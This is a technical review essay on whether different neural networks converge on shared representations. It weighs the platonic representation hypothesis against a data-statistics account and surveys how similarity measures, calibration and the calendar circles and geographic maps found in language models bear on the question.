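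Many texts repeat the false story that Vikings wore horned helmets. On the data account, language models will all associate Vikings with horns, because the words occur together. If models are converging on the world, the association should fade as they improve. Corrections in the corpus don't remove the association between the two words, because a sentence denying the story also puts them together. A language model can learn more than word pairs and may represent the story as a myth, but it learns that from text too. Agreement with a vision model wouldn't settle the matter either, because illustrators have often drawn Vikings with horns.

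Huh and colleagues make predictions about related cases but don't test this one. They expect larger models to state fewer falsehoods, provided that the training data are diverse enough and lose little enough information about the world. Their prediction about bias is closer to the data account, since they expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them.

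Some concepts have no visual counterpart. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Language models can converge on a representation of it because they were all trained on text about free speech, and the data account predicts that they will. A vision model has nothing equivalent to learn from. Conversely, a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that models with fundamentally different information cannot converge on the same representation.

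Two corpora can also describe the same events with different emphasis. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 reports on the same year, of which 100 mention strikes and 200 mention wages. If the topics were independent, we would expect 20 reports in each paper to mention both. One paper has 40 and the other has 10, so the PMI of "strike" and "wages" is 0.69 in the first and −0.69 in the second. The data account predicts different geometries for these words. The broader hypothesis predicts that the difference will shrink as each model trains on more varied text, because both papers covered the same strikes. The proof does not apply to either paper, since it requires a one-to-one observation function and an editor's selection of which aspects of an event to report is not one-to-one.

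Such differences hardly matter for the months, because the symmetry of the calendar produces the circle under many different patterns of emphasis. Researchers therefore cannot use the month circle to distinguish the hypothesis from the data account. They could instead train otherwise identical models on the two newspapers and compare how the models represent words like "strike".

Agreement between language models is especially weak evidence about reality. If several companies trained their models on the same encyclopedia of an invented country, the words for its rivers, kings and festivals would have the same co-occurrence statistics in every training run, so the models would arrive at similar Gram matrices. The derivation doesn't require the sentences to be true. Actual language models train on text that is mostly about the real world, but they also share much of that text, and this overlap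 alone would lead them to agree.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the measured agreement among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to "shared architecture and shared data statistics". Pairs of models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models. High CKA can therefore arise without any learning, but agreement between trained models may have a different source, because training changes the representations.

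### When observations are not one-to-one

In practice, observations fail to be one-to-one in two ways, and only one of them necessarily damages the proof. Suppose the diarist writes "orange sky" for both dawn and dusk. Dusk, like dawn, makes up 10 per cent of events, but it occurs with birdsong at half the chance rate. In the pictures, dawn and dusk have separate PMIs with birdsong, log 3 = 1.10 and log 0.5 = −0.69. In the text, "orange sky" has a single PMI with birdsong, log 1.75 = 0.56, and no amount of further text in the same style will separate dawn from dusk.

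Suppose instead that the diarist has two sentences for dawn and picks one at random each time. Each sentence is half as frequent as dawn and occurs with birdsong half as often as dawn does, so its PMI with birdsong is still log 3. Random variation in wording is therefore harmless. But if the diarist chooses the words to suit the reader, the statistics of the text will depend on the readers as well as the sky.

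Huh and colleagues concede that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models agree up to a limit set by their capacities and by the mutual information between their inputs (how much each input reveals about the other). In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarize very detailed descriptions of photographs at several lengths. Agreement between vision and language models rose as the summaries got longer. A limit on information would produce this result, but they left open whether the limit matters in practice.

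*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even with detailed captions, vision and language models differ mainly because they organize information differently, not because information is missing. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models or two language models. The language models agreed closely with one another about the fine differences between captions, so the captions did contain fine detail, but the vision models arranged it differently.

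A plateau at that length could still reflect details that nobody would put into words. Alexei Efros, one of the researchers on that study, made a similar point when he told Quanta Magazine that people visit art museums even though they could read the catalogue. He and his colleagues propose testing the premise more directly by turning an image into text, rebuilding the image from the text alone, and seeing what has been lost. They add that preserving information isn't enough, because writing out every pixel value as text would make the correspondence one-to-one but destroy what makes language useful.

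They also tested data that paired each image with up to 11 captions, or each caption with up to 12 images. Nearest-neighbour overlap fell as they added pairings, partly because of how the score works. Once an image has near-duplicates with the same caption, those become its nearest neighbours, while the caption's nearest neighbour is still the caption of some other image. A fall in overlap on such data is therefore not by itself evidence against the hypothesis.

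Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) respond differently in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, replacing the premise with the assumption that data have a hidden hierarchy, in which all languages share the abstract levels but differ at the surface levels. They built pairs of artificial languages this way. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which four levels of rules expand into a tree of symbols that ends in words. The two languages in a pair share the upper rules but not the lower ones, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree.

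For such data, one can calculate the best possible way to predict the next word, which is to work up from the words seen so far to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next word. If successive layers of a network carry out successive steps, translated sentences should be most alike in the middle layers, but never identical, because the network must also keep details specific to each language. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in small language models trained on both languages, and between separate models each trained on only one. Agreement was stronger when the languages shared more levels.

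This theory thus predicts partial agreement, whereas under the original proof partial agreement is a shortfall. But the sentences in these experiments don't describe anything. The models agree because the same upper-level rules produced both languages. In real data, such shared causes could include physical events, but also human habits of thought and storytelling.

### From agreement to reality

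Researchers still disagree about how much the representations of different models converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) restricts the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question. Several critics have argued that even strong agreement would not reveal the structure of reality.

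Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that representations from different modalities share a structure. They take no position on whether that structure is growing, accurate or becoming more accurate, and they reject the claim that it captures the fundamental level of reality. They point out that much of what people write and draw does not record an observation. "Dragon" lies near the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese embeddings, and pictures of dragons should lie near pictures of serpents and monsters, so the modalities agree even though no one has ever observed a dragon.

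Huh and colleagues could reply that their definition lets an event be an index for observations, with no physical meaning of its own, so the telling of a dragon story could count as an event. This saves the hypothesis, but "reality" now includes whatever people write, so for language models the hypothesis no longer differs from the data account.

Ramidi and Scharp also cite qualities that depend on the perceiver. If you warm one hand, cool the other and put both in the same water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. They think models agree because people produce texts, pictures and recordings that repeat the patterns in which things occur together in human experience. The colour study fits this explanation as well as the platonic one, because ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths that human eyes detect, and CIELAB is a model of human vision. Data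 from a species with different senses might distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has much of it.

*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that combining more varied data might average out the quirks of each source but would still give only a fuller record of the world as humans measure it. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from instruments that people designed around their own theories and interests. The essay also questions whether there is a single endpoint for models to converge on, because physicists use different theories at different scales and have not combined them all into one. It grants that models may converge strongly across the range of scales that matter to people.

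In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise an objection about what it takes for an internal state to represent something. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in poor light. Does the state represent dogs, with occasional errors, or does it correctly represent "dog or horse in poor light"? The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and correlations cannot solve it. Measures of agreement between models compare tables of similarities, so two networks that both confuse horses with dogs in poor light would match perfectly.

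On one influential view, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and either learning or evolution can give it that function. To learn what a state represents, researchers would then have to find out how later parts of the network use it, as Landau and Keren recommend. They also point out that the hypothesis has a modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The proof supports nothing stronger. But Huh and colleagues also compare their idea with convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, and the critics are right that a match between two Gram matrices cannot establish that.

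### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that different minds will arrive at the same concepts, but for a different reason. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth starts from the observation that little of the information about any part of the world matters far away from it. An engineer predicting how a tank of gas will push on a piston needs the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, not the positions of its molecules. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds, natural or artificial, will find roughly the same ones.

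Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, a hidden quantity of their own choosing. Alice wants a guarantee that she can translate her concept into Bob's terms, meaning that the value of Bob's latent variable will always determine the value of hers. Two conditions together provide it:

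- Mediation: once the latent variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent for two distant regions of the gas. You can determine it from either region alone, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about the molecules in one region by measuring those in the other. The bias of a die mediates between two rolls but fails the redundancy condition, because you cannot determine it from a single roll.

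The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers only if X₁ and X₂ each do. If Bob's variable is natural too, the two latent variables determine each other. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which knowing Bob's variable leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

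In the earlier model of seasonal words, the time of year comes close to being a natural latent. It satisfies mediation because the model assumes that words occur independently given the time of year. Redundancy fails for individual words, because a word such as "ski" only narrows down the date, but two long passages from the same week's diary might each reveal the season.

The theorem does not involve inner products or PMI, and it does not imply a shared geometry. If one model stores a temperature and another stores its cube, each value determines the other, but the distance between hot and cold differs between the models. A translation may therefore exist even where CKA is low. The theorem does not guarantee that the translation is linear or easy to find.

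Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' findings as evidence that networks converge in practice, and ask what could guarantee this convergence. They are interested partly because of AI alignment. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that people express their values in high-level concepts, so a system needs matching concepts to learn those values.

*An Ontology of Representations* accepts the mathematics but disputes the claim that the important variables in the world generally meet the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that a natural latent does not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be computed from either observation alone and accounts for all the dependence between the two. The theorem also applies to whatever the two agents predict, even fiction. If X₁ and X₂ are two halves of a fantasy novel, the colour of the dragon can be part of a natural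 latent.

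## How far whole models converge, and how the answer depends on the measure

If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, models should grow more alike as they improve. Researchers have tested this by running the same thousand or so images or captions through two networks and scoring how similarly the networks arrange them. Between 2024 and 2026 they reached conflicting conclusions, even though several studies used the same models and data. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies scored similarity and corrected for chance.

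### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and training images. They counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model could solve, then measured the models' nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN, with k = 10) on 1,000 photographs of places. Overlap was higher among models that solved many tasks than among weak models. But dozens of the models had each trained on a different collection of images, many of them synthetic, so differences in training data may partly explain the weak models' lower overlap.

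"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision models received the images and the language models received the captions. For each image, the overlap was the share of its ten nearest neighbours whose captions were also among the ten nearest to its own caption. The reported value for two models was the highest across all pairs of their layers. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. The overlap was higher still for CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, and it dropped after CLIP was trained further on image classification.

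The overlap rose to only 0.16 out of 1, so an image shared on average 1.6 of its ten neighbours with its caption, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models. They also reported that centered kernel alignment (CKA) showed only a very weak trend in their early attempts, even between models of the same modality.

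### Chance agreement and calibration

Scores like these need a baseline, the value that two unrelated models would get. For mKNN, the baseline is k/(n − 1) for any two models, where n is the number of items. For CKA, it depends on the models' width, the number of coordinates in their vectors. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) argues that this dependence on width produced much of the apparent convergence in CKA and similar scores.

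The effect is easiest to see with vectors of independent random numbers. When there are many more coordinates than items, any two random vectors are nearly at right angles. Every such set then has almost the same Gram matrix, with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so two unrelated sets look alike. With n items and d coordinates in each model, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). For 1,024 items, this gives:

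| Coordinates in each model | CKA of unrelated random vectors | mKNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their baseline is lower than in the table. But larger models tend to be wider, so a rising baseline can look like convergence.

A second problem is that keeping only the most similar pair of layers favours deep networks. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance similarity scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

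Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, using the same shuffle at every layer, and recompute the highest score over all layer pairs. Repeating this many times shows what chance can produce, and the 95th percentile of the results becomes a threshold c. The calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below the threshold. A perfect match still scores 1.

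Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as in 2024. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to items close together, and found no agreement after calibration. The models' representations matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

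They named this conclusion the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It says that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. This claim is weaker than the platonic one, because two models with identical distances would also have identical neighbours. The experiment gives the platonic hypothesis little support but doesn't refute it.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why neighbours match when distances do not. It proposes that a model represents each item as a sum of directions, one for each of a few attributes. A photograph of a beach might have sand, sea and sunshine. Two models could agree on these attributes, but one could give more weight to sand and the other to sunshine. In both models, the photographs that share the most attributes with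 the beach photograph would be its neighbours, but the exact distances would depend on the weights.

They also question the width explanation. Wider models can place the attribute directions closer to right angles, which reduces interference between attributes, so some of the rise in CKA with width could be real agreement. They found this pattern in the directions that sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into a few learned features) extracted from 30 models, which is a good reason not to treat all of the rise as an artefact. But it doesn't undermine the shuffled baseline, because Gröger and colleagues measured that baseline on the models' actual activations without assuming they were random.

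### Larger collections of images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent. In a collection this small, an image's nearest neighbour may have little in common with it, and two models may have the same nearest neighbour because the collection has no better match. Koepke and colleagues tested a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for each model's neighbours in much larger collections.

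| Items to search | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The larger collections contained closer matches for both models, but usually different ones for each. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million here. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance is not evidence of convergence on one representation.

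When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way for two language models or two vision models, the overlap stayed much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection does not by itself make the score collapse.

The overlap between vision and language was also stable when k grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1 per cent of items. The link with capability depended on k too. With a million items, stronger language models no longer overlapped more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share coarse structure, such as broad categories, and that the 2024 trend was a trend in coarse agreement, which would mean that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was fairly coarse as well.

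They also checked whether the trend had continued. From 55 language models, they selected those that beat the 2024 study's strongest model on at least one benchmark. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted these models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average overlap would have. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

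In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with long captions, the gap between modalities again depended on the measure. They used agreement between vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of that ceiling under CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent under a rank correlation of all the distances between items. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the items vary most, and the modalities agree best on those. When they kept only the top three directions in each model, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest.

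In one of their results, the rank correlation between vision and language reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling within a single category, such as photographs of one breed of dog. The modalities therefore share some of the order within categories too, which fits the coarse-only description less well.

### Spanning trees and distances

Unlike mKNN, CKA covers all pairs of items and compares how similar they are. Either difference could explain why calibration affected the two scores so differently. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations.

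They needed a score that covered the whole collection but ignored exact distances, so they chose the overlap between minimum spanning trees. If the items were towns, the minimum spanning tree would be the road network that connects them all with the shortest total length of road. For n towns, it has n − 1 roads. The score is the share of roads that two models' trees have in common.

After calibration, the tree overlap exceeded chance for each of the same 204 pairs of models. Like mKNN, it generally rose with the models' capacity, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You and colleagues concluded that agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

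They then required distances to match as well. Each shared neighbour or road counted in full only if the two models gave it the same length, after a correction for overall size. Otherwise its weight was

exp(−|log(length in model A / length in model B)| / τ)

where a smaller τ means a stricter test.

| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Share of mKNN left | Share of tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|---|
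| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because the weights can only reduce them. Their rise with capacity also flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. Requiring distances to match made more difference than whether the score was local or global. The strictest tests are very demanding, however. If the two models' lengths typically differed by 10 or 20 per cent, which would be good agreement for some purposes, the shares would be roughly those in the table.

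### Ordering the criteria

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies seem to conflict because they test claims of different strength. They arrange the criteria so that any two models that pass one exactly must also pass the weaker ones below it. The main sequence, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. The models agree on every distance.
2. They agree on every distance after one model is rescaled. CKA equals 1 only in this case.
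3. They put all the distances in the same order.
4. For each item, they rank the other items by distance in the same way.
5. Each item has the same k nearest neighbours in both.

The third criterion implies matching spanning trees but the fourth does not, so matching trees belong on a separate branch. The ideal learners in the platonic argument would meet the first criterion, while the main evidence from 2024 concerns the fifth. Two models can meet the fifth without meeting the first.

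Tree overlap adds less to mKNN than it first appears to. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, because leaving that link out would make the tree longer. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared, so most of the tree overlap repeats mKNN with k = 1. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but no trend with model size was established for them. You and colleagues' case for convergence on a global scale is therefore weaker than their headline result suggests.

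Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap in large collections at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million items lie much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Their experiment used between 256 and 16,384 images. Each doubling of the collection typically cut the overlap between a vision model and a language model by about a third, and between two vision models by 14 per cent. It cut the overlap between two language models that differed only in their random seed by less than 1 per cent. Overlap due to chance alone would halve with each doubling. These results agree with the measurements in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and with its point that vision and language models differ in fine detail.

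Their sharpest criticism concerns calibration. The threshold comes from the highest chance score over all pairs of layers, and for CKA that score tends to come from the layers whose activations vary in the most directions, which need not be the layers that agree best. Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a best score of 0.35 but a threshold of 0.25 because one of its layers raised it. After calibration, the small model scores (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22 and the larger one scores (0.35 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.13, so their order reverses.

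Shi and colleagues found this effect in real model families. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the networks, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Shuffling is still a sound way to test whether two models agree more than they would by chance, but it is weak for comparing models of different sizes, which is necessary to support a claim about convergence.

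There were also only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Preprocessing affected the trends too. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to unit length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. Nearest-neighbour scores are less sensitive to width, but they still depend on preprocessing.

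Shi and colleagues also found that vision and language models differ in which pairs of items they place further apart, so rescaling the distances does not make them match. If the models put all distances in the same order and differed only in how much they stretched the long ones, that could reconcile the results, because such stretching preserves neighbours and lowers CKA. A curve converting one model's distances into the other's would then fit much better than a straight line. For the typical pair of models, the curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy.

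### A test on galaxies

Astronomers have measured the physical properties of many galaxies and observed the same galaxies with different instruments. Their data provide an independent record of what a good representation should contain, which photographs and captions lack. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave observations of galaxies to models from eleven families, nearly all trained mainly on ordinary images or text. They fitted linear probes for each galaxy's stellar mass, rate of star formation and redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance).

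The study paired models of neighbouring sizes within each family and compared each pair's agreement with how well the larger model's probes worked. After calibration, mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.72 with probe accuracy, depending on the telescope, while CKA had no significant relationship with it. Models with better probes also gave more similar neighbourhoods to two kinds of observation of the same galaxies, even when one was an image and the other a spectrum (brightness at each wavelength). Images and spectra share almost no low-level patterns, so this agreement probably reflects something about the galaxies.

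Size alone did not guarantee convergence. In the DINOv3 family, small models are trained to imitate one large model, and the bigger of these small models were closer to the large model but further from all the other models. This suggests that the training target affects what a model converges on.

A follow-up study, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), examined every layer of 36 models and found significant neighbourhood agreement between instruments in all 139 comparisons. But larger models did not agree more once the researchers accounted for width, survey and model family. Probes also were not interchangeable between surveys, despite the shared neighbourhoods. A redshift probe explained about half of the variance within one survey on average, but when the researchers applied it unchanged to the other survey's images, it did worse than guessing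 the average redshift in every case. Agreement about which galaxies are close together does not determine the direction along which redshift increases.

### Language models compared with one another

Most of the dispute concerns vision and language, but the data account is mainly about models that learn from similar text, and the evidence that those models agree is considerably stronger. In the ImageNet experiment, six language models from different families ordered the captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The choice of measure may also matter less for such models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares language models by which words they treat as similar, and finds the same ordering of agreement across depths and model sizes with mKNN as with a version of CKA corrected for chance.

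Some of the most stable pairs share more than their data. The two OpenLLaMA models in the gallery experiment come from one family, and the Pythia models in Shi and colleagues' experiment differ only in their random seed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* excludes pairs within a family because such models share training text and training methods.

Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, on common English words. The models agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones, and the shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. Sampling error follows the same pattern, so an estimate from 100 times as many examples is ten times as precise. The data account would predict this result if each model estimates a word's statistics from its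 own sample of text. However, rare words also tend to break into more tokens, which could separately reduce agreement.

### Concept families inside a whole-model score

The data account makes its clearest predictions about families of related concepts, such as the distances among the twelve months, and none of these whole-model scores tests them directly. If a comparison covered 1,024 items including the months, pairs of months would make up 66 of the 523,776 pairs, or about one in 8,000. CKA would therefore hardly change if the months formed a circle in one model and were in random order in the other.

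Nearest-neighbour overlap could miss the difference too. If both models keep the months closer to one another than to anything else, January's ten nearest neighbours in each model are ten of the other eleven months. Any two such sets share at least nine months, so the overlap for January would be at least 0.9 even if one model had the months in a scrambled order.

A low score can be equally misleading. Two models could have identical circles for the months and identical curves for the years, but one could place the months close to the years while the other places them far apart. CKA over the whole collection would fall even though the geometry within each family matched perfectly.

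Whole-model scores can test a broader version of the data account. In the theory of word embeddings, co-occurrence statistics fix the inner products among all the words in the vocabulary, including words from unrelated families. If the same held for large language models, those trained on similar text should agree globally, and poor agreement among them would count against the broader account. Poor agreement between vision and language models would be a problem for the platonic hypothesis but not for this account, because the things that occur together in photographs differ from the words that occur together in text.

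Applying the same scores to one family at a time would be a more direct test, but correcting for chance would matter even more. For twelve items and the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B, the random-vector formula gives a baseline CKA of 0.995, so a raw score of 0.99 for the months could mean very little. Researchers would need to compare it with the scores they get after shuffling the months in one of the models.

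## Circles, maps and spheres found in different model families

How a model arranges a single family of concepts barely affects whole-model scores, so researchers have also examined families such as the weekdays and the stars one at a time. Several of these families form the same recognisable shape in models from different companies. However, almost every study compared each model with an expected shape rather than with other models, so the evidence for convergence is mostly indirect.

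### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months arranged in order around circles in both OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In both models, the weekdays and the months each had their own group. GPT-2 also had a group for the years of the twentieth century.

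The grouping did not use the calendar, but the researchers recognised the circles by eye and plotted the components that showed them most clearly, usually the second and third. They then combined two scores to rank 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how hard each one was to split into simpler parts. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so the circles also stood out on a measure unrelated to calendars. The ranking was not very stable, though, since another way of combining the scores put months 105th.

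Engels and colleagues also tried a simpler method on Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They asked the models calendar questions, such as which day is two days from Monday, and recorded the activations at the weekday or month. The circle appeared in the top two principal components at many layers.

The circles look more regular in two-dimensional plots than they are. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions, and both rings are visibly bent. Some bending is expected, because the theory of word embeddings predicts a second, higher-frequency wave that bends the ring of months into a saddle shape.

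Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked the order of the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged each weekday's activations over many prompts, then found the shortest closed tour through the seven averages, using every coordinate rather than a chosen plane. The shortest tour always followed the calendar. Seven points have 360 possible tours, so this is unlikely to have happened by chance in all three models. In one set of Llama prompts, neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart, compared with 51 degrees for a regular seven-sided figure.

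Gupta and colleagues argue that the representations of the seven days of the week are separate points rather than samples from a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's representation of Monday towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between two days represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in Llama, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

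The researchers also collected tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that weekday with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together, without changing their arrangement or orientation. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter around each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The arrangement of the seven points is fairly stable across contexts, although a smooth curve through them may have no meaning between the points. That would be consistent with the data account, because co-occurrence counts give positions only to words that occur.

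Finding a circle in a model also does not show how the model does arithmetic. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but works out "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition.

### Letting shapes compete

A search only for circles may miss a shape that fits better. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) therefore scored several candidate shapes on the same activations. For each shape, they calculated the distances it predicts between items, fitted a linear map from the activations into three dimensions to reproduce those distances, and measured the error on held-out items. They tested small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

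The prompts were short stories about three people, each with a date or a duration, followed by a question. For calendar dates, some form of circle fit best in every model family. For durations from one day to four years, the best fit was a line on which equal ratios are equally spaced, so a day and a week are about as far apart as a week and seven weeks. The researchers warn that this spacing could be an artefact, because they had chosen durations already spaced that way.

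The question also affected the shape. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dates formed a circle when the model had to work out who did something first, but formed clusters when it had to pick out the person born in spring. Two models could therefore appear to represent dates differently only because researchers gave them different prompts.

For cities around the world, a sphere fitted best in all three families, but only narrowly.

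| Model | Score for a sphere | Score for the next-best shape |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.14 | 1.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.25 | 2.07 |

The score is the negative logarithm of the error, so higher is better. Scores for competing shapes were often this close, so the researchers had to resample the data many times to tell them apart. The fits did reflect the labels, however. In one test, the researchers fitted a flat, two-dimensional layout with an event's duration along one axis and its starting date along the other. The three small models scored between 2.2 and 2.6, but only about 0.5 after the labels were shuffled.

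Tiblias and colleagues conclude that language models eventually converge to similar structures. Their method supports a weaker claim, because it allows a linear map, which can turn an ellipse into a circle. "Circle" could therefore be the best shape for dates in two models even if one arranged them in a circle and the other in a long ellipse. The study never compared the distances in one model with those in another.

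### Timelines and maps

The evidence for maps began with linear probes. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that such probes could read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from a language model's activations. A probe can succeed even if distances between activations don't match distances on the map, because the directions it uses may account for little of the variation among the activations.

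Karkada and colleagues looked at the directions of greatest spread instead, and compared different kinds of model. Historical years formed an open curve in both Gemma 2 2B and the Wikipedia word vectors. Modell and colleagues found a similar curve in GPT-2 small, where the rank correlation between a year and its position along the curve was above 0.99. They also found loops for calendar dates and colour names in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. The colours followed the order of the colour wheel, although the researchers had first removed weakly saturated and very bright colours, names taken from fruits and gemstones, and some outliers.

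For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues added EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model from Google. They coloured a map of the states by each principal component. If the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between them, the top components should change gradually across the country, giving neighbouring states similar colours. The maps from the word vectors, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B all showed this pattern.

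The researchers judged this agreement by eye and gave no score for it. They also left out Gemma 2 2B's first component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. That makes sense for a study of geography, but the component is still part of the model's geometry, and a model that splits text into tokens differently might not have it. Both neural networks are Google Gemma models, so the comparison is better evidence about different kinds of learner than about independent model families.

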